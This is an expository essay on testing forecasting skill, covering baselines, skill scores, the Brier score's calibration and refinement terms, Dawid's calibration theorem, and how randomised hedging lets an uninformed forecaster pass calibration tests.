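# Calibration and scoring tests as evidence of forecasting skill, and how they can be manipulated

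## Testing whether a forecaster knows anything

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage, that someone assigns to an uncertain event. Weather services publish such forecasts for rain, economists for recessions, seismologists for earthquakes and commentators for elections. The usual way to test whether a forecaster knows anything is to compare past forecasts with what happened. This comparison is easier to compute than to interpret, especially when the forecaster knew beforehand how the test would work.

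Suppose a forecaster announces a chance of rain every morning for a year. On the first day she says 25%, and it rains. Foster and Vohra (2011) begin *Calibration* with this case and ask whether the forecast was wrong. One day can't settle the question, because rain is quite possible at 25%. Judging her requires a record of many days that pairs each probability she gave with its outcome, written as 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not.

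*Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, gives the example of a made-up year of 365 days, 105 of them wet. The forecaster gives no probabilities, only "rain" or "no rain". She says "rain" on 120 days and is right on 82 of them. She says "no rain" on the other 245 days and is right on 222, so overall she is right 83% of the time.

### Skill needs a baseline

Someone who said "no rain" every day that year would have been right 71% of the time, so most of the 83% can be achieved just by knowing how often it rains. A baseline is a forecast anyone could make, such as the base rate (how often the event usually happens), no change from yesterday, the continuation of a trend, or the price in a market. The Developmental Testbed Center's *Attributes of Forecast Quality* also lists older numerical models, which are a tougher standard. Skill is knowledge that makes forecasts more accurate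 than a stated baseline on a stated class of questions.

Meteorologists learned in 1884 to compare a forecaster's accuracy with a baseline. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 tornado forecasts for districts of the central and eastern United States and got 96.6% right. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a person who never forecast a tornado would have scored 98.2% without studying the weather.

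Finley clearly knew something about tornadoes. He issued 100 tornado warnings and tornadoes followed 28 of them, whereas 100 random warnings would have been right about twice. Gilbert devised a score that subtracts the hits expected by chance, and Finley got 0.216, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Finley looked worse than someone who knew nothing because percentage correct was a bad score for so rare an event.

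The general formula for a skill score puts the baseline in twice:

$$\text{skill score} = \frac{\text{forecaster's score} - \text{baseline's score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{baseline's score}}$$

In the made-up year, always forecasting "never rain" is correct on 260 days and the forecaster is correct on 304, so her skill score is 44/105, or 0.42. If the baseline instead forecasts rain on 120 days chosen at random, its expected number of correct days is about 209, and her skill score rises to 0.61 for the same forecasts. *Forecast verification* notes that random chance is usually a poor baseline in meteorology, because the long-term average or yesterday's weather is harder to beat.

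The class of questions matters as much. Suppose a forecaster covers two towns, one wet on 10% of days and the other on 50%, and she repeats those two numbers all year. Her Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, is 0.17. Lower is better, and a baseline forecast of 30% in both towns scores 0.21, so she appears to have skill. Yet within each town she only repeats the base rate. *Forecast verification* warns that pooling unlike cases can inflate skill in this way, and recommends splitting the sample into groups of similar cases, provided each group is large enough to give reliable results.

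### Tests and their two error rates

A test is a rule, chosen in advance, that takes a record and returns pass or fail. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) uses a broader definition, in which the forecaster submits a complete theory that gives a probability for the next outcome after every possible history. The tester can then examine the theory's predictions for histories that didn't occur, which an ordinary track record doesn't include.

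A simple test passes the rain forecaster if, for every percentage she stated on at least 100 days, the share of those days with rain was within ten percentage points of it. Suppose she knows and reports the true chances, and says 70% on exactly 100 days. It should rain on about 70 of them, but there is a roughly 2% chance that it will rain on fewer than 60 or more than 80, and she will fail. Failing a forecaster who knows and reports the true probabilities is a type I error, and the probability of this error, here about 2%, is the false rejection rate. Foster and Vohra say that a test "passes the truth" with probability 1 − ε if such a forecaster passes with at least that probability, whatever process generates the outcomes.

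A test that requires better accuracy than a constant forecast of 50% can fail a real expert. If the subject is tosses of a fair coin, the true probability is 50%, so a forecaster who knows everything there is to know says 50% each time and fails. A tester who can't tell in advance how predictable the subject is, and who doesn't want to reject real experts, needs a test that experts can pass even when their honest forecasts are no more accurate than a constant guess.

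A test can achieve a false rejection rate of zero by passing everybody, so it also matters how often unskilled forecasters pass. That rate depends on how they choose to forecast. Under the ten-point rule, an unskilled forecaster who says 29% every day of the made-up year passes easily, because it rained on 28.8% of the days. One who says 70% on 100 randomly chosen days can expect about 29 of them to be wet, and will fail.

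### What a pass is worth

The evidential ratio is the probability that a skilled forecaster passes the test divided by the probability that an unskilled one does. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior odds that a forecaster is skilled by this ratio gives the odds that she is skilled after she passes.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are skilled, and 95% of both the skilled and the unskilled pass the test. Then 190 skilled and 760 unskilled applicants pass, so one in five of those who pass is skilled, the same proportion as before the test. Although the test rarely fails a skilled applicant, passing is no evidence of skill, because the ratio of the two groups' pass rates is 1.

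If 19% of the unskilled pass a second test, the same 190 skilled people pass along with only 152 unskilled ones, so about 56% of those who pass have skill. Passing raises the odds of skill fivefold, from 1:4 to 5:4. Failing this test is stronger evidence than passing it, because 5% of the skilled fail compared with 81% of the unskilled, which cuts the odds of skill by a factor of about 16.

How strongly a pass favours skill depends only on the ratio between the pass rates of skilled and unskilled forecasters. A very hard test that 9.5% of skilled forecasters and 1.9% of unskilled ones pass would also multiply the odds of skill by five for anyone who passed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states the general principle that the ratio of the probabilities two hypotheses give to the evidence measures how strongly it favours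 one over the other, regardless of how large those probabilities are. The classical school of statistics that goes back to Fisher, Neyman and Pearson rejects this account of evidence.

Some defenders of the principle apply it only when each hypothesis gives the data a definite probability. "She knows the true chances and reports them" nearly does this once the true chances are given, but "She is unskilled" does not, because it covers the person who recites the base rate, the person with the hat and everyone in between. Any figure such as 19% therefore depends on an assumption about how unskilled forecasters behave.

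### Forecasters who know the test

An informed forecaster knows the true probabilities and, unless stated otherwise, reports them. An ignorant forecaster knows nothing about what generates the outcomes, not even the base rate, which an unskilled forecaster may know. She may, however, know the test. A strategic forecaster chooses her reports to do well on the test, whatever she believes. Most real forecasters fall between informed and ignorant.

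Papers on the subject often assume that the informed forecaster is honest and the uninformed one is not. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019), for instance, compares a truthful expert with an uninformed forecaster who wants a false reputation for competence. But an informed forecaster can also have a motive to mislead. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an expert who knows the process and wants to influence a decision-maker while passing a test of whether her percentages match the frequencies. Her forecasts have to be correct on average, but they can still carry less information than the truth would. She lacks what the meteorologist Allan Murphy called consistency, which is a forecast's agreement with the forecaster's own best judgement. Murphy distinguished consistency from quality, the forecast's agreement with what happened, and both from its value to someone making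 a decision.

The strategic forecaster is what separates this subject from ordinary statistics. When a statistician tests whether a coin is fair, the coin's bias stays the same whatever significance level the statistician picks. Pomatto's order of moves is different:

1. The tester announces the test.
2. The forecaster sees it and decides whether to take part.
3. If she does, she makes her forecasts.
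4. The outcomes arrive, and the test returns its verdict.

A forecaster who knows the scoring rule in advance can fit her forecasts to it. If the Signal Corps had promised promotion to anyone with 95% of tornado forecasts correct, an ambitious sergeant would have been sensible never to warn of a tornado. If it had rewarded the share of tornadoes he predicted, he should have warned every day, and he could have followed either strategy without knowing any meteorology.

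Better scores close the obvious loopholes in those two crude ones, but someone who knows only the test can often still pass it. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, treats this finding as the starting point of the field, which he describes as "strategic hypothesis testing". Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, attribute the problem to the tester's own ignorance of the process and her limited data. If every unskilled applicant can pass this way, the 95%-against-95% case becomes a practical problem. As Olszewski and Sandroni observe, the tester then knows the verdict before she sees any outcomes, so she learns nothing from it.

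An announced test also affects who chooses to take it. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models this for drug approval. A regulator announces how strong the statistical evidence must be. Each firm, with a private view of how well its drug works, then decides whether to pay for a trial and how many patients to enrol. In the model, a looser threshold makes trials worthwhile for firms with weaker drugs. Similarly, a lax forecasting test lets more unskilled forecasters pass and also attracts more of them, which lowers the probability that an entrant is skilled before anyone has made a forecast.

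A strict test can keep unskilled forecasters out. Olszewski and Sandroni consider a contract that pays a forecaster for submitting her theory and penalises her if the test later rejects it, with the penalty larger than the payment. If the payment is 1 and the penalty is 2, a skilled forecaster who passes 95% of the time expects to gain 0.90. An unskilled one who passes 19% of the time expects to lose 0.62, so she declines the contract. If she could also pass 95% of the time, she would expect to gain the same 0.90, and the contract would not screen her out.

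### Three questions about one record

People who ask whether a forecaster is "any good" may want to know whether her stated probabilities are reliable, whether she knows anything beyond the baseline, or whether her knowledge will carry over to other questions. These questions can have different answers. The yes/no calls from the made-up year can be turned into percentages, since it rained on 68% of the 120 days when the forecaster said "rain" and on 9% of the other 245. Three people could have used these facts, or failed to use them, in the following ways.

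| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | How often it rained | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recites the base rate | 29% every day | 29% | 0.205 |
| Sorts the days, with the right numbers | 68% on 120 days, 9% on 245 | 68% and 9% | 0.128 |
| Sorts the days, with the wrong numbers | 90% on 120 days, 40% on 245 | 68% and 9% | 0.207 |

The first forecaster is calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. She has no skill against the base rate because she forecasts the base rate every day, and she has a slight advantage in using the year's exact rate, which nobody knows until the year ends. The third forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones just as well as the second, but her numbers are so far off that her Brier score is slightly worse than the first's. A judge who looked only at that score would reject her, but it would be better to keep her and relabel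 her forecasts, reading her "90%" as 68% and her "40%" as 9%.

Real forecasters also give unreliable numbers of this sort. Foster and Vohra quote Philip Tetlock, who studied the predictions of political and economic pundits, as saying that the optimists among them gave an average probability of 65% to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time. Nobody should have taken the optimists' percentages at face value, but these two averages don't show whether they could tell likelier scenarios from less likely ones.

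Whether skill carries over is the hardest of the three to judge from a record. Foster and Vohra contrast calibration, which guarantees that forecasts will at some distant date fit the outcomes seen by then, with a stronger property called merging, under which they will fit the outcomes still to come. A record contains only past outcomes, so anyone who uses it to trust the next forecast also assumes that the next question resembles the old ones. That assumption is mild when a record of rain forecasts is used to trust a forecast of rain in the same town next spring. It needs some argument for a different town, and the rain record is hardly evidence at all for an election forecast.

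## Calibration and what it leaves out

The Brier score adds together two kinds of error, which is why the third rain forecaster could sort the days well and still score badly. A few lines of algebra separate the two errors.

Suppose a record covers $t$ days. On day $s$ the forecaster states a probability $c_s$, and $a_s$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Put all the days with the same stated probability into one bin, and let $\bar a(c_s)$ be the share of wet days in the bin that contains day $s$. Then define

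$$K=\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}\big(c_s-\bar a(c_s)\big)^2,\qquad R=\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}\big(a_s-\bar a(c_s)\big)^2,\qquad B=\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}(a_s-c_s)^2 .$$

$K$ is the calibration score, the average squared gap between the probability she stated and how often it rained when she stated it. $R$ is the refinement score, the average variance of the outcomes inside the bins. $B$ is the Brier score. Glenn Brier's original 1950 version is twice as large for yes/no events. Lower is better for all three scores.

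To connect them, write each day's error as $a_s-c_s=(a_s-\bar a)+(\bar a-c_s)$, where $\bar a$ is short for $\bar a(c_s)$, and square it:

$$(a_s-c_s)^2=(a_s-\bar a)^2+(\bar a-c_s)^2+2(a_s-\bar a)(\bar a-c_s).$$

Within one bin, $\bar a-c_s$ is the same every day, and the deviations $a_s-\bar a$ sum to zero because $\bar a$ is the bin's average. The last term therefore sums to zero over each bin, and averaging over all days leaves $B=R+K$.

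### Labels and sorting

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) treat forecasting as two jobs, sorting days into bins and labelling each bin with a stated percentage. They imagine a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. The first three forecasts below are theirs, and the fourth is an extreme case of bad labelling.

| Forecast on odd (wet) days | Forecast on even (dry) days | $K$ | $R$ | $B$ |
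|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 1/16 | 0 | 1/16 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose wet and dry days alternate. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated after any even number of days, because half of them were wet. But her single bin mixes wet days with dry ones, and its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A forecaster who says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones keeps them in separate bins. She is miscalibrated because her forecasts are all off by 25 points, but her Brier score is only a quarter of the constant forecaster's. A forecaster who says 0% before every wet day and 100% before every dry one has the worst possible Brier score, although reversing her forecasts would make them all correct.

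$K$ measures whether the labels are right, and $R$ measures the sorting. Changing the labels doesn't change $R$, as long as different bins keep different labels. With hindsight we could replace every label by the frequency of rain in its bin, which would bring $K$ to zero and the Brier score down to $R$. In the made-up year, the third forecaster's score of 0.207 is made up of $R = 0.128$ and $K = 0.078$, with a small discrepancy from rounding. The second forecaster has the same $R$, but her $K$ is zero. The base-rate reciter's 0.205 comes entirely from $R$, because she doesn't sort at all.

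A forecaster's knowledge of the weather shows up in how they sort days into bins. Foster and Hart give the example of a climate where rain nearly always lasts exactly two days. A forecaster who has noticed this can put the days that follow a dry day and then a wet one into their own bin, where it rains 90% of the time and the variance is only 0.09. If rain is as random as a fair coin, there is no such pattern, and every forecaster's refinement score stays near 0.25 in the long run. The natural baseline for a refinement score is the variance of the outcomes over the whole record, which is 0.205 in the made-up year. Meteorologists call the reduction from that baseline the resolution, and here it is 0.077.

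The split works only if the bins hold many days. A forecaster who never repeats a number, saying 50.01% today and 50.02% tomorrow, has one day in each bin. Her refinement score is then zero even if she is guessing at coin tosses, and her whole Brier score counts as calibration error. The Brier score hardly changes, which is another reason to accept Foster and Hart's conclusion that testers should judge expertise by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

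### Dawid's theorem

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian forecaster must expect to be well calibrated, even before any outcomes arrive. He told Vovk and Shafer (2023), in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*, that the paper came out of years of meetings with doctors at the Royal College of Physicians, where he began to wonder when a probability has any relation to what one wants to know.

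Dawid's forecaster is a coherent Bayesian. She has one probability distribution, $\Pi$, over everything she might ever observe, and it obeys the laws of probability, so she never regards as fair a set of bets that is certain to lose. Each day she learns what happened, conditions $\Pi$ on it and states her probability of rain for the next day. A critic selects test days by any rule that uses only what she knew when she made the forecast. The rule might pick every day, or days after rain, or days on which she says something close to 30%. Among the first $k$ days, let $\nu_k$ be the number selected, $p_k$ the share of those that were wet, and $\pi_k$ her average forecast on them. Dawid proved that

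$$\Pi\big(\nu_k\to\infty\ \text{ and }\ p_k-\pi_k\not\to 0\big)=0 .$$

She is certain that if the critic never runs out of test days, the gap between her average forecast and the frequency of rain will shrink to zero. With the "close to 30%" rule, this is ordinary calibration.

The proof divides the outcome minus the forecast on each selected day by the number of days selected so far. Given what she knows, her expected value for each term is zero, so the running total is a martingale, a process whose expected next value is always its current value. The expected square of the total never exceeds about 0.41, because the squared divisors 1, 4, 9, 16, ... grow fast enough. A martingale bounded in this way converges with probability one, and a standard lemma then gives $p_k-\pi_k\to0$.

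The certainty in the theorem is the forecaster's own. Joseph Kadane, in a comment on Dawid's paper, pointed out that someone who is sure it will rain on all odd-numbered days and on no even-numbered ones is coherent. Her forecasts would always be right in Foster and Hart's imaginary climate, but almost anywhere else she would be wrong within a week. Coherence alone therefore gives an outsider no reason to expect calibrated forecasts.

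An informed forecaster's $\Pi$ is the true distribution, so by the theorem she will be calibrated in the long run with real probability one. Gross miscalibration over a long record is therefore good evidence that a forecaster is not both informed and truthful. But a forecaster can be calibrated without being informed. Dawid considers one who treats the days as tosses of a coin of unknown bias, and who forecasts $(r+1)/(n+2)$ after $r$ wet days out of $n$. In the alternating climate her forecasts settle near 50% and half the days are wet, so she is calibrated. A critic who selects only the days after a dry day will find that it rained on all of them. Calibration on well-chosen subsets is thus a much stricter requirement than calibration overall.

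The result also depends on quick feedback. Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that if the forecaster looks a week ahead each day, the theory starts to depend on assumptions about the process. For example, suppose that on 1 January someone gives each month of the year a 50% chance of being wetter than normal, because she believes that either all twelve will be or none will. She is coherent but sure that her twelve forecasts will look badly miscalibrated.

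### Why the theorem troubled Dawid

Suppose that every evening the forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. Over several years, the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. An onlooker would tell her to raise her figures. Under her own distribution, however, these events are like independent tosses of a fair coin, so this record gives her no reason to change the next figure. If she starts treating her own "50%" as 80%, she assigns two probabilities to the same event on the same information. Dawid concluded that a forecaster who recalibrates this way is incoherent.

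He found this hard to accept, because forecasters are rarely well calibrated in practice and he thought nobody should give probability zero to something that could easily happen. He advised treating one's own distribution as tentatively as one would a statistical program, and modifying it when a long record contradicts it. He admitted that doing so is incoherent and might not improve the forecasts.

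Kadane was less worried. He argued that to have such a $\Pi$, a forecaster would have to anticipate every future discovery and decide in advance how she would respond to it, which no one can do. This largely removes the problem for real forecasters. Their daily forecasts don't come from one distribution fixed at the start, so they can correct a bad habit without contradicting an earlier commitment.

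Dawid had left open whether some coherent distribution might stay calibrated whatever happened, and Oakes (1985) proved that none does. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, showed that for any forecasting method, the sequences on which it stays calibrated form a "meagre" set, the standard topological notion of a negligible set. A Bayesian gives that set probability one. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, answers a related argument of Belot's, about convergence to the truth, by dropping countable additivity, the rule that lets probabilities be summed over infinitely many exclusive events. Bayesians without that rule may doubt that they will succeed in the limit. But this doesn't help with long finite records, because a coherent forecaster who names 1,000 of those temperatures must still give practically no chance to the maximum exceeding 800 of them.

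### Calibration error in a finite record

Machine-learning researchers usually report calibration as the expected calibration error (ECE), which replaces the squares in $K$ by absolute values:

$$\text{ECE}=\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}\big|c_s-\bar a(c_s)\big| .$$

The third forecaster in the made-up year has an ECE of 0.28, so her percentages were off by 28 points on average.

An informed forecaster usually doesn't score zero either. Suppose the true chance of rain is 50% on each of 100 days, independently, and she says 50% every time. Her ECE is zero only if exactly 50 days are wet, which happens about 8% of the time. On average, the number of wet days differs from 50 by about four, so her ECE averages about 0.04. This sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so with 10,000 forecasts it would be about 0.004. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu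 and Wu, 2025) and *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) both give this rate for the fair-coin case.

Finer bins raise her ECE further, even though her knowledge is still perfect. Suppose instead that the true chances take ten values between 49% and 51%, ten days each, and she reports every one exactly. With only ten days in each bin, her ECE averages about 0.12. If all 100 chances differ slightly, each bin holds a single day and her ECE is about 0.5. Hartline and colleagues describe a version with true chances scattered at random between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who reports them truthfully always has an ECE of at least one third, while someone who says 50% every time has an ECE close to zero if the record is long.

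Evaluators usually measure calibration by grouping nearby forecasts, for instance into 15 ranges of equal width, and comparing the average forecast in each range with how often the event happened. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 cases each time, and found that this method systematically produced large estimates of calibration error.

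Wide ranges cause the opposite problem, because errors in different directions cancel. Suppose it rains on 40% of the days when a forecaster says 60%, and on 60% of the days when she says 40%. If she uses the two numbers equally often, her error is zero with a single range that covers both and 0.20 with separate ranges. The coin-bias forecaster in the alternating climate forecasts 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, 50%, 57%, and it rains every time she says exactly 50%. Her ECE approaches 0.5 with exact bins, but zero with one range around 50%.

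Roelofs and colleagues found that grouping forecasts into ranges with equal numbers of cases gives less biased results than using ranges of equal width, and that the best number of ranges grows with the sample. Even the better methods need a lot of data. In their simulation, with forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1, they could reliably detect miscalibration with fewer than 500 cases only if it exceeded 10 percentage points, and detecting 2 points took more than 10,000 cases. The figures depend on that set-up, but someone with 200 resolved questions and a tidy-looking calibration chart could easily be miscalibrated by several percentage points.

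In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) take a newer approach that doesn't use bins. They learn a relabelling from one part of the record and measure how much it improves the score on the rest. For the Brier score, this improvement estimates $K$, the amount by which the best relabelling would lower the score. The estimate is on average no higher than the true error, so unlike binned ECE it doesn't penalise a calibrated forecaster for sampling noise. However, it can miss miscalibration if the relabelling is poor, and they prove that no unbiased estimator exists even in the simplest setting.

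### Why calibration is still worth having

Calibration is weak evidence of expertise, but it matters to anyone who has to act on a forecast. Suppose a builder loses $1,000 if rain falls on uncovered concrete, and can cover it for $300. Covering is worth the money whenever the chance of rain is above 30%. Over the made-up year, a builder who trusts the second forecaster's numbers covers the concrete on the 120 days with a forecast of 68% and leaves it uncovered on 23 other days when it rains, for a total cost of $59,000. The third forecaster's numbers are 90% and 40%, so a builder who trusts them covers every day and spends $109,500. That is more than the $105,000 the builder would lose by following the base-rate reciter and never covering.

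When labels are right, a user with no other information about the weather can do no better than take them at face value. He doesn't need to know the forecaster's past record or habits. When they are wrong, he needs the record to correct them. Foster and Hart show that he can do this by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the forecaster gave that same number. In the long run, provided she uses a limited set of numbers, this lowers the Brier score by at least her calibration score, whatever the weather does and however she makes her forecasts. A builder who kept a record of the third forecaster's predictions could therefore correct them and get most of the value of the second's.

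## How a forecaster who knows nothing can be calibrated

The builder's correction fixes the labels of a forecaster who can already sort wet days from dry ones. A forecaster who can't sort them, and doesn't even know how often it rains, can also get her labels right on every possible sequence of outcomes, as long as she picks some of her forecasts at random.

### Fixed rules fail

If the forecaster doesn't randomise, a fixed rule determines each forecast from the record so far, and anyone who knows the rule can work out the forecast before she announces it. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe weather that defeats every such rule. It rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Each forecast is therefore off by at least 50 percentage points, and her expected calibration error (ECE) is at least 0.5, however long she goes on.

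Dawid's coin-bias forecaster bases each forecast on the share of wet days so far. If dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry one, her first six forecasts of rain are 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 43%. Her forecasts approach 50%, which is the overall share of wet days, but it is always dry when she says 50% and always rains when she says less.

Dawid's coherent Bayesian derives all her forecasts from one probability distribution, so they follow a fixed rule. In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) constructed random weather in which the chance of rain depends on her forecast but never equals it. On the days when she says 30%, for example, the frequency of rain settles at some other number. Dawid published a similar argument the same year. Real weather does not depend on forecasts, and a fixed rule may do well on it, but no fixed rule is guaranteed to be calibrated.

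### Foster and Vohra's theorem

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomises can have the guarantee. After each day she looks at the record, which gives her a probability for each forecast she might announce. She might say 70% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, and she lets a random draw decide. For any $\varepsilon>0$, however small, there is a procedure of this kind with

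$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\ \sup_{a_1,\dots,a_t}\ \mathbb E\big[\text{ECE}_t\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

The expectation averages over her own draws, and the supremum covers every sequence of outcomes, including those an opponent chooses day by day after studying her procedure and all her past forecasts. The procedure doesn't refer to clouds, seasons or the climate, so it would work equally well on elections or on a list of unrelated yes/no questions.

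Many people refused to believe the result. Foster and Vohra had a technical report ready in 1991, but according to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), journal after journal rejected the paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

### A proof by the minimax theorem

Hart's proof, which he found in 1995, is the shortest. He sets up a game over $T$ days between the forecaster and a "rainmaker", who chooses each day's weather knowing all the earlier weather and forecasts. The rainmaker may choose at random, for instance by making it rain with probability 30%. The forecaster wants a low ECE and the rainmaker wants a high one.

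Imagine that someone tells the forecaster the rainmaker's strategy, so that every morning she knows the true chance of rain. She rounds it to the nearest of $N$ evenly spaced forecasts. With $N=10$ these are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. Her record will still contain two sorts of error:

- Rounding moves each forecast by at most $1/(2N)$, which is five percentage points here.
- Luck makes the number of wet days differ from the expected number. Over $n$ days with the same forecast, the difference averages at most $\tfrac12\sqrt n$ days. The total is largest if she uses all $N$ forecasts equally often, and it then averages at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{NT}$ days, or $\tfrac12\sqrt{N/T}$ per day.

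If the game lasts $T=N^3$ days, the second error is also at most $1/(2N)$, so her expected ECE is at most $1/N$. With ten possible forecasts, 1,000 days are enough to keep her expected ECE at or below 0.10.

This forecaster still has to know the rainmaker's strategy, but the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, removes that need. It applies to games in which each side has finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random. If the forecaster could keep her expected error to 0.10 or less against any strategy of the rainmaker that she knew in advance, then by the theorem she has a single randomised strategy that does so against all of them.

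This step isn't valid in ordinary logic. As Hart points out, every child has a mother but nobody is the mother of every child. Randomising makes the step possible, as it does in the game of matching pennies, where two players each show a side of a coin and one of them wins if the sides match. If that player knew how often her opponent showed heads, she could win at least half the time by always showing the side he showed more often. By tossing her coin, she wins half the time without knowing anything about him.

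The proof shows that a good strategy exists but does not identify it. Searching for it would be hopeless, because each unrandomised strategy must specify a forecast for every possible history of the weather. A game of only ten days with ten possible forecasts has $10^{1023}$ unrandomised strategies.

### The hedging algorithm

Foster and Hart found a procedure that a person could run with pencil and paper. The possible forecasts are $0, 1/N, 2/N, \dots, 1$. For each of these grid points $x$, the forecaster keeps a running sum $G(x)$ of outcome minus forecast over the days when she said $x$. If she has said 25% on four days and two of them were wet, then $G(25\%)=2-4\times0.25=+1$. The sum is positive if it has rained more often than she said and negative if it has rained less often. Her ECE is the sum of the absolute values, $\sum_x|G(x)|$, divided by the number of days.

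Each day she follows two instructions:

1. If some grid point has a sum of exactly zero, forecast it. Unused points count as zero, so she tries each of them early on.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring points $c_1<c_2$ with $G(c_1)>0>G(c_2)$, and choose between them at random with probabilities in inverse proportion to the sizes of their sums.

Such a pair always exists. The sum can't be negative at 0% or positive at 100%, because the frequency of rain can't be below 0% or above 100%. So if no sum is zero, the sign must change from plus to minus somewhere along the grid.

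Let $N=4$, so that the forecasts are 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Suppose she tries each of them once in that order, and it rains on the first two days but not on the next three. Her sums are now +1, +0.75, −0.5, −0.75 and −1, and the sum of their squares, $S$, is 3.375. The next seven days might go as follows, with the sums at 0% and 100% unchanged.

| Day | Sums at 25%, 50% and 75% | Her options | Draw | Weather | $S$ afterwards |
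|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +0.75, −0.50, −0.75 | 25% (prob. 0.40) or 50% (0.60) | 50% | wet | 3.13 |
| 7 | +0.75, 0, −0.75 | 50% for certain | 50% | wet | 3.38 |
| 8 | +0.75, +0.50, −0.75 | 50% (0.60) or 75% (0.40) | 50% | wet | 4.13 |
| 9 | +0.75, +1.00, −0.75 | 50% (0.43) or 75% (0.57) | 75% | wet | 3.81 |
| 10 | +0.75, +1.00, −0.50 | 50% (0.33) or 75% (0.67) | 75% | dry | 5.13 |
| 11 | +0.75, +1.00, −1.25 | 50% (0.56) or 75% (0.44) | 50% | dry | 4.38 |
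| 12 | +0.75, +0.50, −1.25 | 50% (0.71) or 75% (0.29) | 50% | wet | 5.13 |

After two wet days, her options move up from 25% and 50% to 50% and 75%, although she doesn't know why it is raining. Her ECE falls from 0.80 after the fifth day to 0.42 after the twelfth. It is still large because she used five of the twelve days to try out the grid.

To see why $S$ grows slowly, suppose she forecasts $c$ and the outcome is $a$. Only $G(c)$ changes, and $S$ changes by

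$$(G(c)+a-c)^2-G(c)^2=2\,G(c)\,(a-c)+(a-c)^2 .$$

The last term is never more than 1. The other term could be large, because an old error of 50 that gets worse by half a day adds 50 to $S$. But she chooses the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ so that $p_1G(c_1)+p_2G(c_2)=0$. Substituting this into the expected value of the dangerous term gives

$$2\big[p_1G(c_1)(a-c_1)+p_2G(c_2)(a-c_2)\big]=2\,p_1G(c_1)(c_2-c_1)=\frac2N\cdot\frac{|G(c_1)|\,|G(c_2)|}{|G(c_1)|+|G(c_2)|}.$$

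The weather $a$ cancels out. Rain worsens the positive sum and improves the negative one, a dry day does the reverse, and her probabilities balance the two effects. The remaining term is small because neighbouring grid points are only $1/N$ apart. On day 6 it is 0.15 whether it rains or not. Including the squared term, $S$ rises on average by 0.525 if the day is wet and 0.325 if it is dry, so an opponent has little to gain from either choice.

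Adding up these increases over $t$ days gives $\sqrt{\mathbb E[S]}\le t/(2\sqrt2\,N)+\sqrt t$. For comparison, someone who says 50% every day when it never rains has $\sqrt S=t/2$. With a grid of 1% steps, the bound implies a long-run expected ECE of at most about 3.6 percentage points. Foster and Hart improve on this by replacing the sum $G(x)$ with the average error at each grid point, which is $G(x)$ divided by the number of times she has said $x$. The long-run ECE is then at most $1/(2N)$, or half a percentage point on the same grid. No procedure restricted to that grid can guarantee less, because the true chance of rain might be 0.5% every day, halfway between the two lowest forecasts.

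The forecaster chooses her number only for its effect on the errors already in her record, without trying to predict tomorrow's weather. Foster and Hart say that "backcasting" would be a better name for this. They observe in *Calibeating* that a real expert who ran the procedure would have to ignore what she knew about the weather.

Foster and Hart also suggest that the ease of hedging makes well-calibrated forecasters less surprising. Their examples include the "superforecasters" of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme, and the website FiveThirtyEight, which reported in 2019 that 107,962 forecasts of about 10% had come true 9% of the time. Foster and Hart don't think these forecasters consciously hedge, and they note that forecasters are also judged by tougher measures such as the Brier score. They propose checking whether the forecasters' errors tend to offset earlier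 ones, as they would under hedging. A calibration chart can't show this because it leaves out the order of the forecasts.

### What the opponent must not see

Both proofs assume that a day's outcome doesn't depend on that day's random draw. The rainmaker may know the whole record and the probability with which the forecaster will choose each forecast. On day 8 he may know that she will say 50% with probability 0.60 and 75% otherwise, but he has to choose the weather without knowing which she will say. If he could see the draw first, he could again make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry whenever it was 50% or higher, and randomising wouldn't help her.

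The assumption that the outcome doesn't depend on the forecaster's random draw is safe for rain, but less safe when people react to the forecast. A published 80% chance of a bank run might help cause one, since depositors react to the number that was drawn.

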